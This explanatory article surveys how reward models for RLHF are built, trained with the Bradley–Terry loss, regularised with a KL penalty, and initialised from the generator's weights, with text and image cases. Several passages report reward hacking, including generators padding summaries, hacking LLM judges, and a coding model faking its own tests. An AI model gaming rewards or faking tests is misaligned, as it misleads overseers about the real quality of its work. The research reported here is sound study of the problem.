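# Reward models built from the generator they score and trained on user ratings, rankings and behaviour

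## What is a reward model, and how is one built from a text generator?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number predicting how much people would favour that output. Developers train it on records of human judgement, then use its scores to train a generative model, most often a chatbot, to produce outputs that score higher. The generative model is called the generator or, in reinforcement learning, the policy. A learned score is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to state a rule that a computer could apply, and because no team of people could judge every answer a generator produces in training.

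Developers usually build a reward model by copying the weights of the generator or a closely related model, replacing the last layer and training the copy on human judgements. Those judgements may come from paid labellers who compare answers side by side, or from a product's users, who click a thumbs-up or a heart, or stay and read.

The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions. That work produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and its three-stage recipe became standard.

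### From next-token prediction to human feedback

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Inside the network, each token is represented by a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which successive layers transform. The final layer, the unembedding, turns the last token's hidden state into one value for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these values into probabilities.

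In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

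The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses. Usually only the response tokens count towards the loss. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with responses written by their labellers. The resulting model answers questions, but it has only learned to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from minor ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

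The reward model is trained between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, asked labellers which answers were better, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. Then they had the generator answer another 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, changed the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this last stage, the labellers' comparisons affect the generator only through the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

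### Turning the generator into a scorer

A reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model's weights, mainly so that it doesn't have to learn language from the comparisons alone. The copied model can be a smaller one from the same family as the generator. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their largest generator, because this saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

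The builder then replaces the unembedding layer with a scoring head, since the new network doesn't need to predict tokens. The head is a single linear layer that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,096 weights and one constant, which is tiny compared with the billions of weights in the rest of the network. The head's weights start at random values, so its scores are meaningless before training.

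Every token in the text has its own hidden state, and the head needs just one. It takes the last. A language model of this kind runs from left to right, so the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, and the final one alone can reflect the whole prompt and the whole response. (Programs process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones to equal length, so in practice the code looks for the last real token.)

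Finally, the builder trains the network on comparisons, each recording which of two outputs a person preferred for the same prompt. A labeller who ranks more than two outputs produces several comparisons at once. Training usually changes all the weights, both the copied ones and those in the head. Lambert reports that most practitioners make only one pass through the data, because further passes lead the network to memorise it.

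### The Bradley–Terry loss

A comparison contains no score, only a choice, so training needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a score $r$, the formula becomes

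$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

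Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, which the model gave a probability of 31%, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or about 1.17. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, for either choice. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore change the model very little.

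This is a strong assumption, because a single score per answer cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given exactly the same prediction and loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. One could add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 20 from the score of every answer about tax law, and no comparison between two answers to the same prompt would reveal it. The comparisons therefore give no evidence that people would like a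 poem scored 3 more than a piece of code scored 2. Developers fix the overall level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

Within a prompt, by contrast, the size of the gap between two outputs' scores matters as well as its direction. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a generator extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the generator is likely to produce.

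### Ratings and traces of use

All of this requires two outputs for one prompt and a person who chose between them. A product with many users instead collects user signals, which are any records of how a user responded to an output. An explicit rating is a deliberate judgement, such as clicking the thumbs-up under an answer. An implicit signal comes from ordinary use, such as having the chatbot generate the same answer again. A user who does this may have been dissatisfied or may have wanted another version to choose from, and the record alone does not show which.

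The distinction between explicit feedback and behaviour predates chatbots. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to earlier work on ranking search results, where some engineers used explicit feedback and others used clicks. Both kinds of signal are hard to use with the Bradley–Terry loss because they usually apply to one output shown alone. Without a rejected alternative, there is no difference in scores to fit.

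### The drift penalty and reward hacking

Once trained, the reward model normally stays fixed while the generator changes, and the generator can move to outputs unlike any that the labellers judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting generator. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ and output $y$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

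Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator now gives to the output, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. If training has made an answer 150 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the deduction is 0.5 and a score of 1.2 falls to 0.7. An answer that scores 0.8 and has not changed in probability now ranks higher. The average of the logarithm over the generator's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and most authors call the deduction the KL penalty. Implementations usually subtract it token by token and add the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

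Stiennon and colleagues included the term to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Under this objective, the best possible generator's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. The arbitrary level of the scores does no harm here, because adding a constant to the score of every answer for one prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.

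The penalty is there because the score is only an estimate. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes errors, and an optimiser searching for high scores will find outputs that the model overrates. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting such errors, without doing what the score was meant to measure. One such error appeared in the summarisation project. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A generator could exploit this bias towards longer summaries by padding. When Stiennon and colleagues trained generators against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human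 preference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern under controlled conditions. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and watched the gold score. One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold score followed

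$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty's). The curve rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Gao and colleagues also argue that simple random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Under well-behaved noise the true reward would grow more slowly than the score, but it would keep growing. A decline requires errors of another kind, concentrated where the optimiser goes.

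More comparisons push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The formula also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They selected and reweighted outputs from a fixed generator and used no human judges, so the exact law may not hold for full training.

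Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026, but its benefit in experiments has been modest. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A heavy penalty can also remove the benefit of training along with the harm. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding task in which a model trained without the penalty learned to fake its own tests in up to half of its responses. Raising the KL weight suppressed the cheating, but accuracy then stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

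### Learned scorers in 2026

Reward models no longer dominate the training of language models as they did when ChatGPT appeared. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write that reinforcement learning has moved to verifiable rewards, which are automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. A language model can be optimised against such checks for much longer than against a reward model. But the checks only work for tasks with a checkable result, and many requests to chatbots don't have one.

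For open-ended work, the main alternative is to prompt a language model to act as judge, often with a written list of criteria called a rubric. One reason to do this, according to *C2* (2026), is that reward models that output a single number are sensitive to superficial features and generalise poorly to unfamiliar subjects. But Lambert finds that judges tend to score less accurately than dedicated reward models in tests, and generators can exploit judges too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every generator trained against a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first learned to hack it, at all four strengths of the KL penalty tested.

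Some developers combine a reward model with a judge. Baldo and colleagues trained generators for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used only a reward model, its scores kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They then had a language model inspect samples during training and write penalties for habits that the reward model appeared to score too highly. A judge applied these penalties to every output. With the penalties, training could run longer before quality declined, and the finished generators did better on the benchmarks.

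## Why start the reward model from the generator's own weights?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built their reward model from GPT-2, the language model they would then train as the generator, because the reward model "needs to understand language". Researchers at Meta later argued that the reward model should have the same knowledge as the generator. A copy of the generator also already handles the kind of text it will score well, and it uses the same tokenizer and code.

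These reasons differ in how strongly they favour the generator's own weights over another model's. A developer can start the reward model from the same checkpoint as the generator, from a model of the same family but a different size, or from an unrelated model. Models of different sizes cannot share weights because their layers have different dimensions, and developers usually pretrain each size separately. Models in a family normally share a tokenizer, an architecture and most of their training text. If a small reward model works well for a much larger generator of the same family, that is evidence that shared weights are unnecessary, although a shared family may still help.

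### Too few comparisons to teach a language

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the chat models it released in 2023, more than in any of the public datasets its researchers list for comparison. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on those models, gives an average length of about 800 tokens per example, so the collection contains over a billion tokens of text, while pretraining uses trillions. The gap in training signal is even wider, because every token in pretraining is a target to predict, whereas a comparison adds only which answer won. That is at most one bit of information, so all 1.4 million choices would fit in a file of less than 200 kilobytes.

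A network with random weights would have to learn from labellers' choices what words mean, what a question is and which facts are true before it could learn what labellers like. A pretrained network already produces hidden states that separate cheerful passages from gloomy ones. Reward training then only has to find which of these distinctions matter to labellers. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the happiest of four continuations of a passage of fiction. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained generator's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and 10,000 or 20,000 choices gave about the same result.

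The shortage of comparisons also led Askell and colleagues (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021) to add a stage between pretraining and human feedback, in which they trained the reward model on public data that already included human judgements, from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. The model then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy, and its final accuracy was often higher too. Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) used the same extra stage and still found comparisons scarce. In the formula they fitted to their helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy about twice as much as doubling the parameters.

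All this is a strong reason to start from a pretrained model but only a weak reason to choose the generator, since any capable language model supplies grammar and general knowledge. For example, *Llama 2* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had not been trained on Meta's comparisons, agreed with the labellers on 58.6% of the helpfulness test set when asked to choose the better of two answers. Guessing would give 50%. Two public reward models, built from much smaller language models, scored 52.8% and 53.8%. Meta's own helpfulness model reached 63.2%, but it had trained on comparisons from the same source as the test, so its lead is weak evidence that its starting weights helped.

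### Should the reward model know what the generator knows?

Meta's argument is specific to the generator. Its team started the reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that, as *Llama 2* puts it, the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. Otherwise the two might have an "information mismatch", which could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (fluent but false statements). The two-sentence passage does not explain how. Either model could have information the other lacks, and the two cases are not equally harmful.

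Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the generator's weights encode the date but the reward model's do not. The reward model cannot distinguish the right date from a wrong one, so it scores answers on other features, such as fluency, detail and confidence. A made-up date stated confidently then scores as high as the right date stated confidently, and higher than the right date with a caveat. Training on these scores does not favour the right date over a made-up one, and it rewards leaving out caveats even when the generator is uncertain.

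In the opposite case, the reward model can identify the correct date but the generator cannot recall it. When the generator samples many answers in training, a few will contain the correct date by luck. These score highly, so the update makes precise, confident dates more probable, even for questions where the next guess will be wrong. The harm depends on how low a wrong date scores. Suppose a correct date scores 2, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong date −1. A generator that guesses correctly one time in five averages 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so admitting ignorance scores better. If a wrong date scored only −0.25, guessing would average 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the generator would learn to guess. A reward model with more knowledge than the generator can therefore train it to admit ignorance, provided the labellers' choices led to a large enough penalty for errors. This requires identifying which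 answers are wrong, so a reward model with less knowledge than the generator can't do it, whatever the labellers wanted.

*Llama 2* supports the argument only with reasoning, but an experiment by Bai and colleagues provides some relevant evidence. They split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, one set to train generators and the other to check the results. The generators came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every generator trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Generators trained against smaller reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter reward model used for checking. If matching the reward model's knowledge to the generator's were most important, the matched series should have done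 better. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the large reward model used for checking may share errors with the large one used in training, which weakens the test. Even so, the result suggests that using a reward model that knows more than the generator does less harm than using a small one.

A reward model copied from the generator may not use the knowledge it inherits. Bai and colleagues tested their 52-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of answers written to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found three pairs on which it was confidently wrong. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a question about American presidential elections, the reward model strongly preferred an answer that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win at 250 (it is 270).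 The correct figures are so widely published that they were very probably in the pretraining text. The weights may have held them without the score reflecting them, because the reward model was trained to predict which answer a crowdworker would choose, and a crowdworker may not look up the electoral college. Bai and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that researchers had written the bad answer by hand and the reward model had been trained only on text from language models.

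The knowledge argument is therefore better read as a case for a reward model that has at least as much knowledge as the generator. In practice, this often means copying the generator, because it is often the most capable model the developer has.

### Familiar text and shared code

A neural network is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. The generator's weights give high probability to its own outputs, so a fresh copy of those weights should rarely process them badly. This advantage is probably small for text, because modern language models process each other's fluent English well, and processing a sentence well doesn't mean a model can predict whether people would like it.

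The advantage also wears off as training changes the generator. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly unless it is trained on comparisons between the newest outputs. Meta's team collected comparisons in weekly batches for this reason, even though their reward models started from chat checkpoints. Almost all of Bai and colleagues' comparisons were of outputs from 52-billion-parameter models, yet generators more than fifty times smaller still improved when trained on the resulting scores. The smaller models' runs were less stable, which Bai and colleagues think was probably because their outputs were unlike those in the comparisons. On both accounts, the reward model needs comparisons of text like the generator's current outputs, and new comparisons can provide that whatever weights the reward model started from.

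Starting from the generator's weights has small practical benefits. If both models split text into tokens in the same way, the generator's tokens can go straight into the reward model. Otherwise a program must turn them back into text and split it again without losing the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Meta kept the architecture and settings of its pretrained models for the reward models and changed only the last layer, so the same code could load, train and run both. A smaller model from the same family would have the same benefits, so none of them requires using the generator's own weights.

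### How practice changed after 2019

Ziegler and colleagues first tried using a single network as both generator and reward model, with one head for writing and another for scoring. They hoped the reward model would improve along with the generator and so be harder to exploit. Sharing a network would also save computation, but the network overfitted to the labelled examples. The generator trained on 2 million sampled outputs and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so keeping the network good at both tasks meant going through the labels many times. They settled on two separate networks with the same starting weights. When they collected new labels during training and retrained the reward model, they started each time from the original language model rather than the current generator.

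The two most recent projects in the table below come from Meta's consumer products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of the Meta AI chatbot partly on users' heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

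| Year | Source | Generator | Reward model's starting checkpoint | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774M | The same GPT-2 | Same checkpoint |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Fine-tuned summarisers, 1.3B and 6.7B | The summariser of the same size | Same checkpoint |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, 1.3B, 6B and 175B | A 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | Same family, mostly different size |
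| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Assistants, 13M to 52B | Pretrained models, 13M to 52B, after the extra stage on public judgements | Common ancestor at equal size, otherwise same family |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Llama 2-Chat, up to 70B | Chat model checkpoints | Same checkpoint or a close relative |
| 2025 | Han and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | The 70B model for helpfulness, the 8B model for safety and hearts | Same checkpoint, or same family and smaller |
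| 2026 | Nie and colleagues | Fifteen versions, beginning from Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 70B for preferences, mainly 8B for user signals | Same family |

In the first two projects, the generator and the reward model started from the same weights. Anthropic's generator and reward model were not copies of each other, even when they were the same size. Both came from a pretrained model, but the generator went through context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a long prompt as it would with one, while the reward model was trained on data from Stack Exchange and Reddit. By 2025 Meta was choosing a model size for each task. Nie and colleagues tried both 8 and 70 billion parameters for predicting user signals, such as whether a user would continue the conversation, and mostly used the smaller model because it needed less compute and fitted the data well enough. They used the larger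 model to predict annotators' preferences, their main source of reward.

None of the language projects in the table used an unrelated model. This reflects convenience as much as quality, since each developer already had a family of models to choose from.

InstructGPT is the clearest departure from starting the reward model from the generator's own weights. Ouyang and colleagues write in the main text that the reward model started from the supervised fine-tuned model. In an appendix, however, they report that the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, most of them tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. They attribute this choice mostly to "historical reasons" and say they got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model.

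That remark is the most direct evidence in these papers on whether the exact checkpoint matters, and it suggests that the choice hardly matters. But it is one sentence without figures, and all three starting points were GPT-3 models. It shows that a reward model could work without the generator's supervised fine-tuning, but not whether it could have been built from an unrelated model.

In the same appendix, Ouyang and colleagues explain why they chose reward models with 6 billion parameters. Models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, so the choice gave up some accuracy in predicting labellers' preferences. But in preliminary experiments, the smaller models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong generators.

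Meta's argument implies that training a 175-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, as InstructGPT did, should lead to hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A reward model needs little knowledge of its own for such tasks, because it can check a summary against the source. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, requires more knowledge, and InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to it about twice as often as GPT-3. The smaller reward model evidently did not ruin the generator, but one of the generator's own size might have done better, and the comparison with GPT-3 cannot rule that out.

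### The value network

Another reason for choosing 6 billion parameters was the way PPO trains the generator. An answer may be hundreds of tokens long but receives only one reward, so PPO has to estimate which tokens contributed to it. It does this with a value network, which at each token predicts the final reward from the text so far. If the prediction halfway through an answer is 0.5 and the finished answer receives 1.2, the second half went better than expected by 0.7, and PPO makes its tokens more probable. If the answer receives 0.1, PPO makes them less probable.

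Stiennon and colleagues started the value network from the trained reward model, as did Ouyang and colleagues. The two networks have nearly the same task. Once an answer is complete, the value network should predict the reward model's score, minus any drift penalty, so a copy of the reward model is almost right at the last token before any further training. At earlier tokens, the copy has to score unfinished text, which the reward model wasn't trained to do, but it already encodes the features that will determine the final score. A value network started from the plain language model would have to learn those features during reinforcement learning, while its poor predictions were already affecting the generator's training.

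Ziegler and colleagues used one network both to generate text and, through a second head, to predict its reward. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because early corrections to the value predictions could partly destroy the generator's pretrained abilities.

The value network starts as a copy of the reward model, so the reward model has to be a good starting point for further training as well as a good judge of answers. Ouyang and colleagues were concerned about the instability of 175-billion-parameter reward models partly because it made them poor starting points for a value network. Using a smaller reward model also saved more computation than its size alone suggests, because the value network was smaller too. PPO with a drift penalty involves four networks: the generator, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value network. If each has 175 billion parameters,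 the total is 700 billion. If the reward model and value network have 6 billion each, the total is 362 billion.

The value network also has to make a prediction at each of the generator's tokens, so it must divide text in the same places. All the InstructGPT models used GPT-3's tokenizer, which is why a small GPT-3 could act as the value network for a large one. An unrelated reward model with a different tokenizer could still score finished answers, but it would be awkward to use as a value network. This constraint applies only to algorithms that use a value network. Han and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt and trained on the best, which requires a reward model but no value network.

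### Scoring half-finished images

Reward models for image generators have usually been built from an unrelated model. Early ones started from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and many newer ones start from vision-language models, which read images and text and write text. Both kinds take finished pictures as input. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. They work on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the latent into pixels only at the end.

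A developer who wants to reward individual steps therefore has to score a noisy latent, which is not yet an image. To use an ordinary image reward model, the developer must have the generator predict the finished image from the latent, decode the prediction into pixels and score the result. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang et al., 2025) points out that predictions from the early, noisy steps are badly blurred and look nothing like the clear photographs on which CLIP trained. A diffusion model, by contrast, is pretrained entirely on noisy latents and receives the noise level as an input. The familiarity argument was weak for text, but it is stronger here because models derived from the generator can read noisy latents, which other models cannot process.

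Zhang and colleagues built their latent reward model from the denoising network and text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The reward model reduces the noisy latent to one vector and the prompt to another, and its score measures how closely they point in the same direction. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on Pick-a-Pic, a public set of comparisons between images, after adding noise to both images in each pair.

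Adding noise to two images can remove the reason one was preferred. If the winner had finer detail but followed the prompt less faithfully than the loser, noise wipes out the detail and leaves the worse match. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which automatic measures rated the winner at least as good a match to the prompt as the loser and not much less attractive, about 169,000 of some 512,000.

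The new method trains the generator by sampling four possible next states from the same noisy latent, scoring all four, and raising the probability of the best relative to the worst. It raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 42.6 to 48.4 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions in the prompt. An earlier step-by-step method with a CLIP-based reward model lowered the score to 40.5. The new method took 23 GPU hours, including training the reward model, compared with 80 for the earlier one.

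Most of the gain came from the noisiest steps, which are the hardest for ordinary reward models to score. Training only on those steps gave 48.3, nearly the full improvement, while training only on the cleanest steps gave 40.1, below the generator's score before this training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early, noisy steps determine an image's layout and style, while the late steps determine only its texture.

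They also tested whether the reward model must share the generator's weights or only its latent format, by using the reward model made from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to train two other generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has different weights but uses the same encoder to turn images into latents, and its GenEval score rose from 48.6 to 56.0. SDXL is a larger model with a different encoder, and its score fell from 49.4 to 40.9. The reward model needed to work on the same latents as the generator, but it did not need to be a copy of the generator or even as good. The encoder's role resembles that of a tokenizer for text, except that software can convert tokens back to text exactly and with little computation, while half-denoised latents from different encoders have no common form like text.

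Starting from a diffusion model also has a drawback, because unlike CLIP, it isn't pretrained to match images to captions. When Zhang and colleagues filtered their data more strictly, keeping only pairs in which the winner was also at least as attractive as the loser, the reward model's scores came to depend mainly on looks and much less on the prompt.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, extended the idea to finished images, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the starting point and about 800,000 comparisons. They replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with a close relative, the Thurstone model, and made its uncertainty grow with the noise:

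$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. A gap of 0.2 between two scores means a 92% chance that people prefer A if the images are clean, and 58% if $\sigma$ is 0.5. The same human label can then serve at every noise level without forcing the network to be confident about images it can barely make out. To score a finished image, the system adds several different amounts of noise and combines what the network extracts from each version. On benchmarks of human preference, it clearly beat earlier reward models made from diffusion models and came close to the best vision-language ones, at a fraction of their computing cost.

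## Does a shared starting point give better training results?

For text generators, the most direct test of the starting checkpoint is in *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI. They built a benchmark for reward models and found that a high score predicted usefulness when the reward models only picked the best of several finished outputs. But when the reward models were used to train a generator, some of the highest-scoring ones were among the least useful, and these had started from a different model than the generator.

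The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Most prompts come with four answers, only one of them correct. The reward model gets a point if it scores the correct answer highest, so guessing would score 25%.

### Picking outputs and training a generator

The generator in both experiments was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which is Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B after the institute's own supervised fine-tuning. In the first experiment, it wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of skills such as arithmetic, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the one it scored highest counted as the generator's response. The reward models' average test results correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The team chose a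 fairly weak generator because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made little difference.

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train this generator with PPO and measured the results on nine tests. The generator averaged 54.1 before training. The table shows ten of the 17 runs, with a slash between two runs of the same kind. The Tulu comparisons are about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork comparisons are about 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their figures can't be compared with each other.

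| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Comparisons | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Generator after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (the generator) | Tulu | 60.0 / 59.1 | 53.6 / 53.0 | 59.5 / 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (the generator) | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 / 71.9 | 56.4 / 55.7 | 54.5 / 55.8 |
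| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 / 64.8 | 52.4 / 51.7 | 59.8 / 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (the generator) | Skywork | 66.7 / 65.6 | 50.0 / 49.2 | 57.0 / 58.5 |

The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama, had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking outputs. The best of them raised the generator's average by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it by 6.1 points, to 60.2. Even a reward model that the team had deliberately spoiled by reversing labels in its training data, with a benchmark score of 42.0, raised the average to 56.4.

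The first four rows of the table allow a fair comparison because those reward models were trained with the same settings and, within each pair of rows, differ only in their starting checkpoint. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered scores by 3.1 to 5.9 points. Repeated runs with the same settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the generator both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should have the same lineage as the generator, meaning the chain of checkpoints it descends from. In this experiment, a shared pretrained ancestor was not enough. The reward model didn't have to start from the generator itself, though, since those that started from a later stage of Tulu's training worked just as well.

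### What else could explain the result?

All 17 runs trained the same generator, so the result may have nothing to do with lineage. Reward models made from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might train every generator badly, perhaps because their errors are easy to exploit. Malik and colleagues could have tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model and checking whether the Llama-based ones then did better, but they did not. They also used only reward models with the generator's tokenizer, because PPO is harder to implement otherwise, so no run used a reward model from an unrelated family.

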